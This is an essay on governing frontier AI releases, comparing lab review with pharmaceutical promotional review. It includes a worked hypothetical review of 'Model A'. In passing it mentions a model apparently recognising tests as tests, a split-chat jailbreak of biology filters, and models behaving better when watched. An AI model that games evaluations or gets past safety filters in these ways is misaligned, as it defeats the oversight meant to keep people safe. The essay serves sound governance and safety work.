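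Reviewers who compare documents may also miss a hazard that none of the documents mention. DeepMind's safety case assumed that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight can't cause it. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved any stealth. A reviewer who only compared DeepMind's test results with its claims wouldn't have thought of them, so someone on the committee should have the job of arguing that the model is dangerous. (Bloomfield helped devise the review method the team used, so their praise for the method isn't neutral, but the counterexamples don't depend on it.)

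Arguing the other side helps less if the model's behaviour makes the evidence misleading. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, which would weaken the results. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Reading the test report more carefully wouldn't solve either problem. The objection is right on this point, and a lab should limit what a model can access even after the reviewers approve it.

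Unlike a printed brochure, a model and its uses also change after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The UK's two-year limit on certificates is a slower version of the same idea. A lab could give each approval an expiry date and list events that would end it sooner, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a successful attack on the safeguards. Deciding which changes are too small to count is difficult. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. Deleting one phrase from Drug A's advertisement could turn it into off-label promotion, so a lab shouldn't assume that a small edit to a model's instructions has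 a small effect.

The timing of promotional review is a worse fit. Drug companies review a piece shortly before the public sees it, which is too late for a model. Axios reports that one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents was a research model that the company didn't intend for general release. A release review would never have examined it. All three incidents also happened during testing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a review that waits for test results can't prevent harm from the tests.

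A lab therefore needs approvals before testers give a model tools or switch off its safeguards, before staff use it widely, and before release. A version of Google DeepMind's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) required the company's governance function to find the safety case adequate before external or large-scale internal deployment. SB 53 requires less. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and the state keeps them confidential.

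Extra approvals would slow research, but labs can stop work when they think the reason is good enough. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before being used again.

Reviewers also need feedback on how well they catch problems, but severe harm may be too rare to provide it. Drug reviewers have a milder version of this problem. A lab could test its committee by planting errors instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose someone outside the committee plants 20 errors in submissions over a year, such as a miscounted result or an undisclosed tool, and before launch removes any that the reviewers miss. If the reviewers find 12, they missed 40% of them. With so few errors, their long-run miss rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%,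 but most labs and drug companies know even less about their reviewers. The test wouldn't measure how well reviewers find problems that nobody thought to plant.

### Two proposals for who decides

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces about the responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources of a board created to reduce risks from its AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board for models that a lab uses internally.

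| | Schuett and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the board covers | Several possible duties, including model releases | Internal use of highly advanced models |
| Who tests the model | Mainly the company, though the board can commission its own review | The team, made up of the lab's technical and governance staff |
| Who sits on the board | Employees or outsiders | Outside experts, or government officials |
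| Whether its decision binds | The company chooses | Yes |
| What happens after approval | Depends on the board's duties | The board monitors use with the team's help |

Schuett and colleagues don't recommend a single board design. An internal board can get information more easily, but management can disband it. An external board is more independent and can bind the company through a contract, though the company could still ignore the board and accept liability for breaking the contract. Their suggestion that the company's directors could overrule the board only by matching its voting majority would suit the override problem well. If the board blocked Model A by four votes to one, 80% of the directors would have to vote for release.

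They also describe how such boards fail. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The board's voting rules didn't matter because Axon hadn't asked it to vote. Google closed another board a week after announcing it, following protests about some members.

Under the proposal from Stix and colleagues, the team tests a new model, applies restrictions and reports to the board. The board decides whether staff may use the model, which staff, and for what. The team switches on access only after that decision. This order is the proposal's best feature because the model stays off if the board refuses or hasn't decided, just as a UK drug brochure can't be distributed until someone certifies it. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the directors can reverse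 a decision that the chief executive has already made.

The proposal relies on the lab to appoint an external board and on a team of the lab's employees to provide most of the board's evidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold, overemphasise or misrepresent information, intentionally or not. Stix and colleagues let the board ask for more tests and consult outside experts, which helps if its members know what to ask for.

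Their board would also have a lot to do, since its suggested tasks include daily reviews of how staff use the models. None of the existing external boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work, and Axon's had only two official meetings a year. It would be more practical to leave daily monitoring and routine approvals to staff, and give the outside board the riskiest models and any case in which an executive wants to override a reviewer. Neither paper tests its design on a real lab, so this combination is only a reasonable guess.

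### Model A goes through review

Suppose Model A's lab adopts a procedure like this, and the launch is ten days away. The product team submits the claim that Model A "gives amateurs no significant help in making a biological weapon". It attaches the model's fingerprint, a list of its tools and intended users, and the transcripts of 300 failed attempts by the lab's testers to get dangerous instructions out of the model.

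The four specialists work separately and write down their findings before they see one another's:

| Reviewer | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | What counts as "significant help"? | The tests asked for recipes, but the release standard also covers help with failed experiments |
| Safeguards tester | Can I get past the filters myself? | Splitting a request across several chats worked in 4 of 50 attempts |
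| Systems engineer | Is the tested version the one going live? | No, the launch version can also search the web |
| Lawyer | Would the published claim mislead anyone? | Yes, because it doesn't mention that every test was a single chat in English |

The signatory reads all of this and refuses to certify the claim. The head of product objects that the tester is an expert who spent three days on the attack, and that an amateur wouldn't manage it. The biologist replies that an amateur wouldn't have to, because one expert could post the method online. They disagree about how people will behave after launch, which testing can't settle by the deadline.

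The safety staff still want an extra month of work. The chief executive wants to launch on time but can't alone override an objection about severe harm, so the dispute goes to the board committee on day six, with a one-page statement from each side. The committee allows a limited launch without web search and requires the lab to block detailed laboratory biology for anyone whose identity and job it hasn't checked. The full version has to wait until the extra month of work is done.

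The limited version is a new configuration, so the lab tests it again. The tester tries the split-chat method 200 times and never succeeds, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The lab also runs the biologist's missing tests on failed experiments, and the filters block every request. The team replaces its original claim with an account of which attacks the testers tried, how often and in what language. The specialists approve, and the signatory certifies that the new text is accurate and that, in their judgement, the limited version meets the release standard.

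The record contains the original claim, the four findings, the product head's objection, the committee's reasons and the fingerprint of the approved version. The approval expires after 90 days, or earlier if the lab adds a tool or someone gets past the filters. The lab publishes a summary that leaves out how the split-chat attack works.

Three months later, an outside auditor asks for a list of every copy of Model A running on the lab's computers and compares it with the approvals. Within an afternoon, the auditor finds one copy that has no approval. A research team has been using it for more than three months, since before the submission, with web access and no biology filter, because its members thought the rules applied only to products.

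The procedure caught the undisclosed web search, the split-chat attack and the misleading claim before launch. It also stopped the chief executive from settling the matter privately. It caught the research team's copy too late to prevent any harm, so the lab also needs a technical block on running unapproved models.

The review would also take a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single safety case, with little help from DeepMind. Doing the same work in the eight working days before Model A's launch would take about ten full-time reviewers. Reviewers inside the lab should be faster because they can ask the developers questions, but they would still need to start before the model is finished.

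Some faults would probably still get through. The tester's 200 attempts would almost certainly miss an attack that works only once in 10,000. A danger unrelated to biology might never come up, because the lab chose its specialists for the hazard it already knew about. And if Model A behaves better when it recognises a test, the safeguards tester's results would be as misleading as those in the submission.
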